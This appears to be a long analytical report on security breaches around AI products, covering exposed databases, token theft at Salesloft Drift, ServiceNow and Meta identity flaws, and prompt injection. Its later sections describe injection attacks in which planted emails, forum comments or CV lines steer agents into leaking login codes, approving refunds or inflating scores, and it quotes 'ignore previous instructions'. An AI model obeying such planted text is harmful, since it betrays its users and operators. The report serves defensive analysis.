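Writers still disagree about how to classify these cases. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes Lilli as a breach of "the prompt layer". D'Angelo, whose company sells AI testing, calls it an application security failure that reached an AI system. His label fits the repair better, since McKinsey had to close endpoints and retraining the model would have fixed nothing. Wharton's label is useful as a warning about what an intruder could do next.

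Rehme and colleagues blame pressure from managers, which they think keeps attention on what the model can do and makes infrastructure an afterthought. Their findings are consistent with that explanation, but they saw the organisation's server, not its review schedule. It is also unknown how Paradox and McKinsey divided their reviews between the model and the infrastructure. Both may have tested their infrastructure at length and still missed these flaws.

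CodeWall later broke into platforms at McKinsey's two main rivals, BCG and Bain. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes another public list of endpoints, one of which ran database commands for anybody who sent them. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, CodeWall reports getting in with a username and password from a file that every visitor's browser could download. CodeWall presents this as three successes out of three, but its agent picked BCG because the firm seemed likely to have the same problems as McKinsey, and the reports don't mention how many other companies, if any, the agent tried and failed to break into.

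## How common are exposed databases and missing access controls?

Scans of thousands of apps and websites can show how common exposed databases and missing access controls are, which a few break-ins, such as those at McHire and Lilli, can't. The rates found in these scans range from under 1% to 98%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The lowest rates are for databases that a stranger could read, and the highest is for weaknesses of any kind, including trivial ones.

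### Keys in the code of AI apps

A hardcoded secret is a password or key written into an app's code, where anyone who downloads the app can find it by taking the file apart. Cybernews, a news site with its own security researchers, started with 1.8 million Android apps and picked out the 38,630 that advertised AI features. Of these, 72% contained at least one hardcoded secret, according to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*.

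Many of these "secrets" are not very sensitive. SC Media's *Android AI apps expose millions of files due to hardcoded secrets* gives an average of 5.1 per app, with over 81% tied to Google Cloud. The security news site iHLS notes that they include project identifiers and service endpoints, which an app uses to find its cloud services. The app needs these identifiers to work, and a properly configured database will still block unauthorized users who have them. The share of AI apps with a secret worth stealing is therefore below 72%, perhaps far below.

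Some API keys have become more dangerous since developers published them. Google keys that begin with "AIza" used to count as low-risk identifiers for services such as Google Maps. If someone later enables Gemini, Google's language model, in the same cloud project, the old keys may start to work for Gemini too, according to ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026). Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 keys on public websites that worked for Gemini. A company that published a Maps key years ago could now be paying for someone else's Gemini use, even if it never changed its app.

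A smaller study is more informative about apps that contain a language model. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports that researchers at Wake Forest University analysed 444 such iOS apps and found that 282 (64%) exposed credentials or backend access that an outsider could exploit. The researchers found some of these by intercepting traffic between an app and the services it used. An AI feature adds a risk here, because an app without a language model has no model supplier's key to leak, but exposing credentials is an old mistake.

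### Are AI apps worse than other apps?

The 72% means little without a figure for ordinary apps to compare it with. Intelligibberish's *Android AI Apps Leaked 730TB of User Data* (2026) reports a figure of about 70% for 156,000 iOS apps in general.

Many apps store their data in Firebase, a Google service that provides a ready-made database. Cybernews found 285 open Firebase databases among the AI apps it examined. For comparison, the pseudonymous researcher MrBruh, in *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, checked the 1.5 million most popular Android apps of every kind and found 11,126 that exposed user records.

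| Apps examined | What the researchers counted | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|
| 38,630 Android apps with AI features | At least one hardcoded secret | 72% |
| 156,000 iOS apps of all kinds | At least one hardcoded secret | About 70% |
| 38,630 Android apps with AI features | Open Firebase database | 0.7% |
| 1.5 million popular Android apps of all kinds | Firebase database exposing user records | 0.7% |

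The evidence is too weak to establish that the rates match this closely. The first two rows compare different phone systems, and the share for Android apps in general may be lower. In 2022, Cybernews found hardcoded secrets in over half of 30,000 Android apps, according to BetaNews' *Thousands of Android apps leak hard-coded secrets* (2022). For the last row, MrBruh's program registered a dummy account where it could, then counted the entries in the "users" collection. This method finds databases that are open to anyone who signs up, but misses apps that store customer records under another name. Cybernews may have used a stricter or looser test. Still, if AI apps had these flaws several times as often as other apps, the scans would probably have shown it.

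However, AI apps often hold more intimate data than something like a torch app, which might leak an email address. A chatbot can leak everything a person has asked it. TechRadar also reports clear signs that automated attacks had already compromised hundreds of the Firebase databases in the Cybernews scan.

### Firehound and Chat & Ask AI

CovertLabs, a security research lab, runs Firehound, a public register of iOS apps that expose user data. In January 2026 it listed 198 apps, 196 of which exposed data, according to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*. Intelligibberish presents this as a test of 198 AI apps that nearly all of them failed, but the figure is not a rate of exposure among AI apps, because Firehound is a list of apps that expose data.

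But TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* describes the 198 as apps that the project had already identified as leaking, so the share of them that leak doesn't show how common leaks are among apps in general. Some coverage gives 103 out of 200 apps, which would be a usable rate of about half if someone chose the 200 before testing them. The register also isn't limited to AI apps, since it includes apps for education, health and fitness, and design.

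Chat & Ask AI, a chatbot app by the company Codeway, was at the top of the list. The register listed 406 million exposed records from more than 18 million users, including names, email addresses and complete chat histories with 380 million messages, according to Volvoikar (2026), in *iOS Apps Have Been Leaking Users' Information. Here’s How to Stop It*. Intelligibberish reports 300 million messages from 25 million users. The two accounts may rest on counts from different dates, or one may be an estimate. In both accounts, the average is more than ten exposed messages per user.

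The cause was a misconfigured Firebase database. As with McHire, the conversations would have been readable even if the chatbot had refused every hostile prompt. The same mistake may be most harmful in companion apps, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, from Oversecured, which sells app scanning, reports exposed cloud keys and conversations in several of these apps. It does not name them because the flaws had not been fixed.

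### Apps that AI built

Lovable is a service that builds working apps, including their databases, from customers' plain-language descriptions. The apps don't have to contain any AI, so scans of them measure AI-written code and the habits of the people who publish it.

These apps often have one less layer of protection than the furniture shop. When Maya looks up an order, her browser sends a request to the shop's server, which queries the database. In many Lovable apps, the browser queries the database directly, using a key that every visitor receives. Supabase, a hosting service, usually runs the database, which is supposed to be protected by row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine which rows each user may read. If the shop worked this way and nobody had switched the rules on, its page would still show Maya only her own orders, because it requests only those.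 The app would therefore seem to its builder to work perfectly, but Maya could copy the key from the page's code and request everyone's orders.

In November 2026, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field published the largest study of Lovable apps, together with the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. The researchers looked for Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and examined those that used Supabase. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) and Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, report these numbers:

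| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Lovable projects in the archive, December 2025 to September 2026 | 159,041 |
| Projects that use Supabase | 34,545 |
| Projects that send database records to a visitor who has not logged in | 24,664 |
| Projects with email addresses in those records | 7,403 |
| Projects that a classifier flagged as exposing sensitive personal data | About 4,000 |

The last row comes closest to a count of leaks, at about 12% of the projects on Supabase, or 2.5% of all the projects in the archive. The 24,664 also covers database records meant to be public, such as a shop's list of sofas. The 7,403 is still too broad, since some of the email addresses are public contact details or test data. Ganglani gives 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but that percentage only fits if the denominator is the 24,664.

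A program made the final selection, keeping apps to which it assigned a confidence score of at least 85%. If those scores were accurate, no more than about 600 of the 4,000 should be mistakes. Some of the selections were almost certainly correct, because the databases contained more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, over 200,000 chat messages, and 280,000 emails that one provider had sent to its customers.

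The true number could be higher, because Crissy Field skipped Lovable's built-in database and didn't download whole tables. The percentage could be too high or too low, because the apps in a web archive are not a random sample. Crissy Field also sells security reviews. It withheld the exact mistakes to avoid publishing instructions, but KIberblick and Ganglani point to missing or overly broad row-level rules.

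A broader scan found a lower rate. In September 2026, the security company UpGuard reported 16,326 Supabase databases that anyone could read. UpGuard blamed apps designed by AI coding agents, according to Loupia (2026) in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. The scan covered about 300,000 websites, according to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, an Abbi Labs sales page that quotes the study. So about 5% of the websites had a readable database, and 3% had one containing personal data.

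UpGuard and Crissy Field tested for exposed data differently, so the 12% and 3% figures don't establish that Lovable apps are four times as likely to expose data as other sites on Supabase. UpGuard asked each site for a table called "users", while Crissy Field started with whatever tables the page itself loaded and then made further requests, which should find more. UpGuard's 300,000 sites also include an unknown number built by AI, so neither study has a comparison group made up only of apps that people wrote themselves.

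Other scans of AI-built apps show how much depends on the definition:

- Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) supplies the 98%. Only 16% of the sites had a critical flaw, and just over half of all the findings were of low severity or merely informational.
- RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 public "assets" made with four popular tools. About 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), which checked several of them itself. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026) describes the 5,000 as apps with essentially no authentication, which is a different fault. A public restaurant menu has no authentication either.
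- A social media post quoted on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page about an earlier Lovable flaw, says that a researcher in 2025 could read the databases of 170 out of 1,645 Lovable apps. That is about 10%, close to the 2026 figure, although the two samples and tests differ.

This kind of failure also happens without AI. Adalo lets people build apps without writing code. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of vulnerabilities, warned that Adalo's database did not check record ownership on the server, so a logged-in user of any Adalo app could request another user's records. The warning covered more than a million apps. Part of Lovable's problem probably comes from letting people without security training publish databases, whether or not AI writes the code.

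### Whose job is it to close them?

The Adalo flaw was in the platform, so customers could not fix it themselves. Lovable's customers can fix missing access rules in their own apps, and the company disputed the 2025 vulnerability record on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Lovable runs a quick scan for missing access rules and other problems when a customer publishes an app, but the customer has to start the more thorough scan.

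Google took a similar position on Firebase. It told MrBruh that it cannot know whether a customer meant to make an app's data public, and closed the report as "Intended Behavior". Google warns developers by email about insecure rules. MrBruh found that the Firebase website also warns them when anyone can read the data without registering, but not when anyone can register and then read it.

Warnings alone don't seem to get many exposed databases fixed. MrBruh emailed the developers of the exposed apps, and 8,270 of the messages arrived. A month later, developers had fixed 228 databases.

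Safer defaults may do more, because they work even if nobody reads the email. Supabase stopped exposing new tables to outside requests by default on 30 October 2026, but existing tables keep the access they had, so the change doesn't protect the apps that Crissy Field found. Developers can also override private defaults. Google says Firebase databases are private by default, but more than 11,000 developers or teams had evidently changed that setting.

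### What breached organisations report

Scans find exposed systems whether or not anyone has broken into them, while IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* survey, which the Ponemon Institute carries out, covers organisations that know they had a breach. According to IBM (2025), 13% of 600 such organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. Among those reporting a breach of this kind, 97% lacked AI access controls, which limit who and what can use a model and its data. According to IBM (2026), more than 20% of 602 organisations had an AI-related breach, and Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls.

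All the organisations in both years had been breached in some way, so the 20% is much higher than the rate for companies in general. The rise from 13% may only mean that more companies now have AI systems to attack. The fall from 97% to 92% involves very few organisations, since about two of those with an AI breach had the controls in 2025 and about ten in 2026.

The survey also misses the kind of exposure that the scans find, because owners can't report a breach if they never learn that strangers can read their database. And the 2026 survey included only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, so an exposure the size of Chat & Ask AI's would have been far too large to qualify.

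The 92% sounds damning, but it depends on how many organisations lack these controls anyway. If 92% of all companies did, the figure would show no link between controls and breaches. Security Management reports that 40% of organisations use access controls on AI models and data. Taking the AI breach rate as 20%, the calculation for 1,000 organisations goes as follows:

1. 400 organisations have the controls and 600 don't.
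2. 200 organisations have an AI-related breach.
3. 92% of those 200, or 184, lack the controls. The other 16 have them.
4. The breach rate is 184 out of 600 (31%) without controls and 16 out of 400 (4%) with them.

That is nearly an eightfold difference, but it assumes that both percentages describe the same controls. The 92% lacked "proper" controls, while the 40% used controls "at all". A company with one shared password for its chatbot might count as having controls in the second figure and lacking them in the first. IBM's 2025 announcement uses "proper" in its headline and drops the word in its text, so the distinction may be accidental. The result is very sensitive to it, though:

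| Share of all organisations with proper controls | AI breach rate without them | AI breach rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 23% | 8% |
| 8% | 20% | 20% |

Even the eightfold difference would not prove that missing controls cause breaches. A company that restricts who can use its models probably also updates its software and trains its staff, and any of these could explain the lower rate. Hindsight may also affect the answers, since an organisation that has just had an AI breach has a reason to call its controls inadequate, while one with the same controls that was not breached may still think they are fine. Other organisations may have added controls after a breach and then reported having them, which would make the difference look smaller. A missing access check can let an intruder in, as it did at McHire and Lilli, so some causal effect is very likely, but the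 survey can't show how large it is.

IBM found that the most common causes of AI-related breaches in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). Together, these account for 54% of the breaches if each organisation named one cause, but may account for as little as 27% if they could name several. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives about one in five for APIs, connected applications and cloud errors together, which is too low to fit either reading of IBM's figures.

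IBM describes both causes as weaknesses in "surrounding systems". That fits a cloud misconfiguration, but a compromised plug-in is harder to classify. An attacker might break into it with a stolen token, or might use prompt injection to make the model misuse it, and the second attack would also involve the model's behaviour.

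## How do identity systems fail around AI features?

An identity system consists of the accounts, sessions, tokens and permissions that determine who or what may act. IBM found that most organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, but its survey can't show how intruders get past existing controls. Incidents at Salesloft, ServiceNow and Meta are more informative because the companies or outside investigators published what went wrong.

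An AI assistant is more useful if it can reach other services, such as email or customer records, and it may need them at night, when no employee is there to log in. Developers therefore give it credentials that work for a long time. The assistant also serves many people, and giving it one powerful account is often easier than making it act with each person's own permissions. The furniture shop, for example, let its assistant read every customer's orders through a single database account. Some companies also let assistants handle account problems, including password resets, where a mistake can give the wrong person control of the account.

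These problems can also occur without AI. Calendar apps store credentials for other services, and call centre staff reset passwords. But an AI assistant may do both for anyone who opens the chat.

### How a delegated access token works

Suppose the furniture shop keeps its customer records with an outside service and wants its assistant to add a note there after each chat. The shop's manager, Helen, could give the assistant her password, but then it could do anything she can. A delegated access token lets one program use part of someone's access to another service. Most services issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth, which works roughly like this:

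1. Helen clicks "connect" in the assistant's settings, and her browser opens the records service's own login page.
2. She enters her password there and a code from her phone. The company that runs the assistant sees neither.
3. The records service lists what the assistant is asking to do, such as reading customer records and adding notes, and she approves it.
4. The records service issues two tokens to the assistant's server. The access token expires fairly soon, often within hours. The refresh token lasts much longer, in some cases until someone revokes it.
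5. After each chat, the server sends the access token along with its request. The records service checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then adds the note.
6. When the access token expires, the server uses the refresh token to get a new one, without involving Helen.

The password and the phone code matter only in step 2. A thief who copies a valid access token from the assistant's server starts at step 5, where the records service doesn't check either. Helen may not notice, because the requests seem to come from an assistant she approved. Changing her password may not stop the thief, since many services leave existing tokens valid after a password change, so someone has to revoke them.

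Some safeguards make stolen tokens less useful. Getting a new access token often requires both the refresh token and a secret belonging to the assistant's maker, though a thief already on the maker's server may find the secret too. Some services also tie a token to a cryptographic key or accept it only from certain network addresses, so a copy doesn't work elsewhere.

The company that makes the assistant holds tokens from every business that connects it. Stealing Helen's password would expose one shop's records, but breaking into that company could expose the records of all its customers.

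### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses use to talk to potential customers. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought it in 2024. According to The Record, businesses typically connect Drift to their other systems, including Salesforce, a service that stores customer data.

Salesloft hired Mandiant, an incident response firm owned by Google, to find out how attackers had obtained its customers' tokens. Mandiant found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment and took the tokens for customers' connections to other services. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not explain how anyone got into the GitHub account.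 The intruder may have reached AWS with a cloud password left in the downloaded code, though this is a guess.

The thefts from customers ran from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, including details of users, sales opportunities and support cases. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials.

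Attackers have reason to search support cases for credentials, because people sometimes paste passwords into tickets. iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds* describes the data more mildly, as business contact information and case metadata. Neither account gives the number of working credentials the attackers found, so the damage beyond Salesforce is hard to estimate.

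On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. They reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who had relied on the earlier advice could have left other tokens working for another week.

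Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, a later article in The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably much higher than 22, because a company can lose data without announcing it, but the attackers may not have taken data from all 700.

In the Drift campaign, the fault was in how Salesloft protected the permissions its customers had delegated. The attackers took genuine tokens from Drift's own cloud environment and did not have to manipulate Drift's model. Salesforce's identity check accepted the tokens, as it was designed to, and Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift, which may be true of the chat software.

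Broad permissions probably made the theft worse. A chat agent may need to look up a contact or record a conversation, but it is less clear why it would need access to thousands of support cases. Some customers may have had a good reason to allow this, and others may have approved whatever permissions were requested.

The intruder got in through systems that Salesloft's cloud and code-hosting security staff would normally have reviewed. Customers could not have tested Drift's cloud environment without Salesloft's consent. They could have reviewed the permissions they gave Drift, but a Salesforce administrator in the sales department may approve such a connection without the security team ever seeing the request.

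The theft would also have been hard to detect. The attackers' requests would appear in the logs under the "Drift connection user", the same account Drift used for its normal work in Salesforce, so someone would have to notice an odd volume of data or an unfamiliar network address. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained, and Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check them for unusual activity by that account.

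The label "AI" could easily mislead anyone counting incidents. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* and Foulger's *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (2026) both accurately describe Drift as an AI agent. A breached customer might therefore report an AI-related breach in a survey, even though the same theft could have happened at a company that made a calendar app.

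### ServiceNow's Virtual Agent

Large organisations use ServiceNow to manage IT support and other internal requests. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows for tasks such as ordering a laptop or filing a ticket. Employees can reach it from chat programs such as Slack, without logging in to ServiceNow. An add-on called Now Assist AI Agents lets outside programs give instructions to AI agents, which can plan and carry out less predictable tasks.

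When ServiceNow receives a message from outside, it has to establish whether to trust the program that sent it and which employee the message is from. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that the connections supplied with the AI add-on did both badly. According to AppOmni, a program proved that it was trusted by presenting a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had given every customer the same one. ServiceNow then identified the employee by email address alone. An attacker who knew the secret could therefore impersonate anyone whose email address they knew, without a password, single sign-on or a second factor.

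Costello considered this flaw alone a relatively small risk. An attacker could send the support staff a message that seemed to come from an administrator, perhaps asking for a new account, but would not receive the reply. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create records in any table of their system, including the tables that list users and their roles. By impersonating an administrator, Costello got this agent to create a new account and give it administrator rights, which would give an attacker access to nearly everything the organisation kept in ServiceNow.

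Two apparent safeguards did not stop the impostor. An agent only had to be active for someone to run it, although administrators generally believed that in normal use it also had to be deployed to a chat channel. The agent also asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before assigning the role, but it asked in the same conversation, so the impostor could approve both requests himself. A confirmation sent to the real administrator's phone would have been much harder to fake.

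One remedy for the furniture shop's assistant was to run its order lookup with the current customer's permissions. ServiceNow's agents worked similarly, acting with the permissions of the user they were serving, but this offered no protection when the software misidentified that user.

The main fault was therefore in the identity check, and the agent's permissions increased the damage. The model may have behaved correctly, since a request to create accounts is normal from an administrator. Verifying who was asking would have been a much better fix than training the model to scrutinize requests more closely.

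NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, based mostly on information from ServiceNow, describes the impersonation but classifies the weakness as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. That category fits the agent's power better than it fits the acceptance of an email address as identification. A researcher who sorted vulnerabilities by CWE number would count this one as a permission problem and could miss the failed identity check. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 also came from ServiceNow; NIST had not provided one.

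ServiceNow fixed the flaw a week after AppOmni reported it, by changing the secret and removing the example agent. On 30 October, it installed the update for most of its hosted customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). AppOmni told all cloud-hosted customers that they needed to do nothing, but NIST's record refers to updates provided to hosted customers with "unique configurations" and includes advice to install any missing update.

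ServiceNow disclosed the flaw in January 2026. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the October fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. This is somewhat reassuring, but an impostor's actions could look like those of the employee being impersonated. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe "AI-driven" vulnerability yet found. That ranking is hard to assess because AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and there are no known victims.

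Whoever reviews ServiceNow's APIs and login methods should have found the shared secret. It would have been visible in the configuration supplied to customers, and a code reviewer could object to it without knowing anything about language models. Testing the agent's answers would not have revealed it.

Customers were less likely to find the login flaw, but they could have asked which agents were active and what those agents could do. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when the chatbot links a message to an account, reviewing agents before deployment, and switching off unused ones. The last step is easy to overlook, and a customer who reviewed only the agents it had deployed would have missed the one Costello used.

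### Meta's support assistant

A password reset normally sends a link to the email address already on file. The person asking doesn't know the password, so access to that mailbox serves as proof of identity. In spring 2026, attackers used an AI-assisted support tool at Meta to get reset links sent to their own addresses and took over other people's Instagram accounts.

Meta designed its High Touch Support tool to send reset links to people locked out of Instagram. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, Meta admitted that its system had not properly checked whether the address someone gave matched the one on the account. As a result, the system sent reset links to addresses it should have rejected.

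The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on them.

Two-factor authentication helped in the Meta case. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could request a reset even for a protected account, but Meta wrote that they could log in afterwards only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. These attackers still had to use the normal login page, whereas the stolen tokens in the Drift case and ServiceNow's email check let attackers act without visiting it.

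The sources differ on what the assistant was allowed to do. Krebs on Security describes it as adding a new email address to an existing account during the reset. Meta's letter mentions only a link sent to an address that did not belong to the account. Permission to change the address on file would be more dangerous, because later reset links and security warnings might also go to the attacker.

Meta said that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". This is probably accurate about the model, since the attackers seem to have needed no jailbreak and Meta promised to fix the address check. But it understates the failure of the product as a whole. Meta let an assistant start password resets without making sure that this route had the protection a reset needs.

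Human support staff can make the same mistake. The UK government's guidance on penetration testing gives almost the same attack as an example, with a contact centre instead of the assistant. A careful employee might have become suspicious after several odd requests, but the server should have rejected the wrong address whether a person or the assistant was handling the request.

Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told CPO Magazine that the case showed why authorising AI agents is harder and more important than authentication. He also said that Meta's bot had "verified nothing about who was asking", which most security engineers would call a failure of authentication. Both descriptions partly fit, because the missing check concerned identity and the assistant also had permission to act before anyone had established who was asking. Moore thinks the industry concentrates too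 much on what AI says. He may be right, but this case is weak evidence because Meta has not published how it divided its review between the model and the systems around it.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the start of the breach to 17 April. Meta's counting method makes that figure closer to a maximum, although *this week in security* reported it as "at least" 20,225. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose account someone had probably entered afterwards. Some of those people may have been owners getting back into their own accounts. The number of attempted hijackings could be higher, since the count excludes accounts protected by a second factor.

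Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, more than six weeks after the breach began, as instructions were spreading on Telegram that day. The timing suggests that public posts alerted the company, although its letter doesn't explain how it found out. An automatic alert for reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses might have caught the attack in April. Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users verify their identity. It also began checking similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

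The team responsible for logins and account recovery would normally review this part. A reviewer can test it easily by requesting a reset for a test account and supplying an address that doesn't belong to it. But according to Techlicious, Meta switched the assistant on for every Facebook and Instagram account in March, and at least two teams could plausibly own a new feature like this. The assistant's developers may have assumed that the recovery system checked addresses, while the recovery team may have assumed that the assistant would pass on only already-checked addresses. This would explain the gap, but nobody outside Meta knows whether it happened.

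### The ChatGPT session flaw

In September 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point reported a ChatGPT flaw that is only partly an identity failure. ChatGPT runs a user's code in a container, an isolated environment that other accounts are not supposed to be able to access. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that containers could not contact one another directly but could all reach the same internal service for software packages. One account's container could leave notes on that service that another account's container could read.

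The researchers used this shared space to pass commands to a victim's session and collect the results. In their demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved the victim's email through a Gmail account that the victim had already connected, so, as with Drift, the attacker needed no password. But the attack did require a planted instruction, for example in a shared conversation that the victim opened, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026).

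The model was therefore at fault for following an instruction from the wrong party, and the internal service was at fault for failing to keep one account's data from another. The Gmail permission was legitimate, though it determined what the attacker could take. An AI red team would normally test the planted instruction. Testing the separation between accounts is a job for infrastructure engineers, who would have had to consider the package service as well as direct connections. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service.

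OpenAI also offers an "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app performs an action. The approval request should go to the account's real owner, whereas at ServiceNow Costello could give the confirmation himself. The setting would still protect the owner only if they noticed that a question about something else had led to a request for their email.

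## When is the model's behaviour the way in?

Prompt injection still matters in a security review, even though the attackers who misused Meta's support assistant don't seem to have needed a jailbreak. The model's input is sometimes the only part of a product that an outsider can reach. In other cases, the harm is the model's answer itself, and fixing a database or a login wouldn't prevent it.

The CV-scoring tool in David C's example is of the second kind. Even if the tool can read only CVs, and its logins and database are secure, a hidden line in a CV can raise the candidate's score. The model already has permission to write scores, and the candidate needs only a higher one. A code reviewer would find nothing to fix, so someone has to test the model with hostile CVs or check its recommendations.

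### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

A parameterised query keeps the order number out of the database command, so the database looks up "48213 OR 1=1" as an order number and finds no match. This works for any value an attacker enters, and a reviewer can confirm it by reading the code.

A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token from the system prompt, Maya's question and a stranger's product review together. Developers can put labels around the review to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too. They make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the review, but they don't rule it out. Training a model to give priority to its operator has the same limit. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

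Making an attack less likely to succeed may not be enough if the attacker can keep trying, whereas repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker sends 100 versions of an instruction, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A defence that stops 99.9% reduces this to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will do better than these figures, and one whose 100 versions all resemble each other may do worse.

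David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of leaks then led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites, though it may be less rare than this account suggests, since it was still Cobalt's most common finding in AI applications in 2024. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection as companies add models to most of their software. If that happens, developers will have no complete fix to adopt afterwards.

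They can still limit the damage. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. At the furniture shop, the assistant would lose access to Maya's orders once it had read a stranger's review. This would stop the attack in which a planted instruction made the assistant email her order history to the attacker. It would also make the assistant less useful, because Maya couldn't ask what other customers think of a sofa and then ask, in the same conversation, when hers will arrive.

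### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email that led Copilot to leak data without the recipient clicking on anything.

This kind of attack needs no login, because anyone can send an email. Copilot has a legitimate reason to read both the email and the recipient's other documents, so stricter permission checks might not help. Training staff not to click on suspicious links doesn't help either.

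Data can leak without a user's click only if the product sends it out automatically. For example, some chat programs automatically load any image that appears in an answer. If an attacker gets the model to include an image whose web address contains a confidential sentence, the program sends that sentence to the attacker's server when it requests the image. Blocking such requests would stop the leak even if the model still followed the attacker's instruction.

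Such a safeguard can itself be defeated. In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported Check Point's account of how a weakness elsewhere in the ChatGPT application had defeated Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to limit leaks from prompt injection.

### Tests of customer-service chatbots

In 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends by testing customer-service agents. Many of the tests were no more technical than sending an unusual email. The write-up, *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), is good evidence that an attacker can break into a product just by talking to it. But several of the attacks would have worked even if the model had never followed instructions from the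 wrong party.

Some chatbots, for instance, looked up a customer's account from the "From" line of an email, where a sender can put any address. An attacker could write as the victim, ask for account details and copy in a second address to receive the reply. The model did what a customer seemed to be asking. Trusting the "From" line is the same kind of mistake ServiceNow made when it identified employees by email address alone.

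Another attack exploited comments in email addresses, which mail servers ignore. De Ceukelaire wrote from an address whose comment contained a victim's address. The agent copied the whole address into a request to the company's own server, which read the comment as the account to look up and returned the victim's profile. The attack is closely related to SQL injection, and the conventional fix is to encode the address so that the server treats it as a single value.

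In other tests, the model's behaviour mattered more:

- **A stolen login code.** The attacker emails a company's support inbox, posing as the social network X, and tells the agent what to do with the next message from that sender. The attacker then requests a password reset for the company's own X account. X sends a genuine code to the inbox, and an agent that remembers the earlier instruction passes the code to the attacker's server.
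- **A forged approval.** The attacker writes an email that appears to quote an earlier reply from the support team. The company's software displays the quotation as a real message, and the agent treats a $4,200 refund as already approved.
- **An invented discount.** The attacker mentions a promotional code that doesn't exist in a comment on the company's forum. The software that collects documents for the chatbot indexes the comment along with official pages, and the chatbot offers the code to customers.

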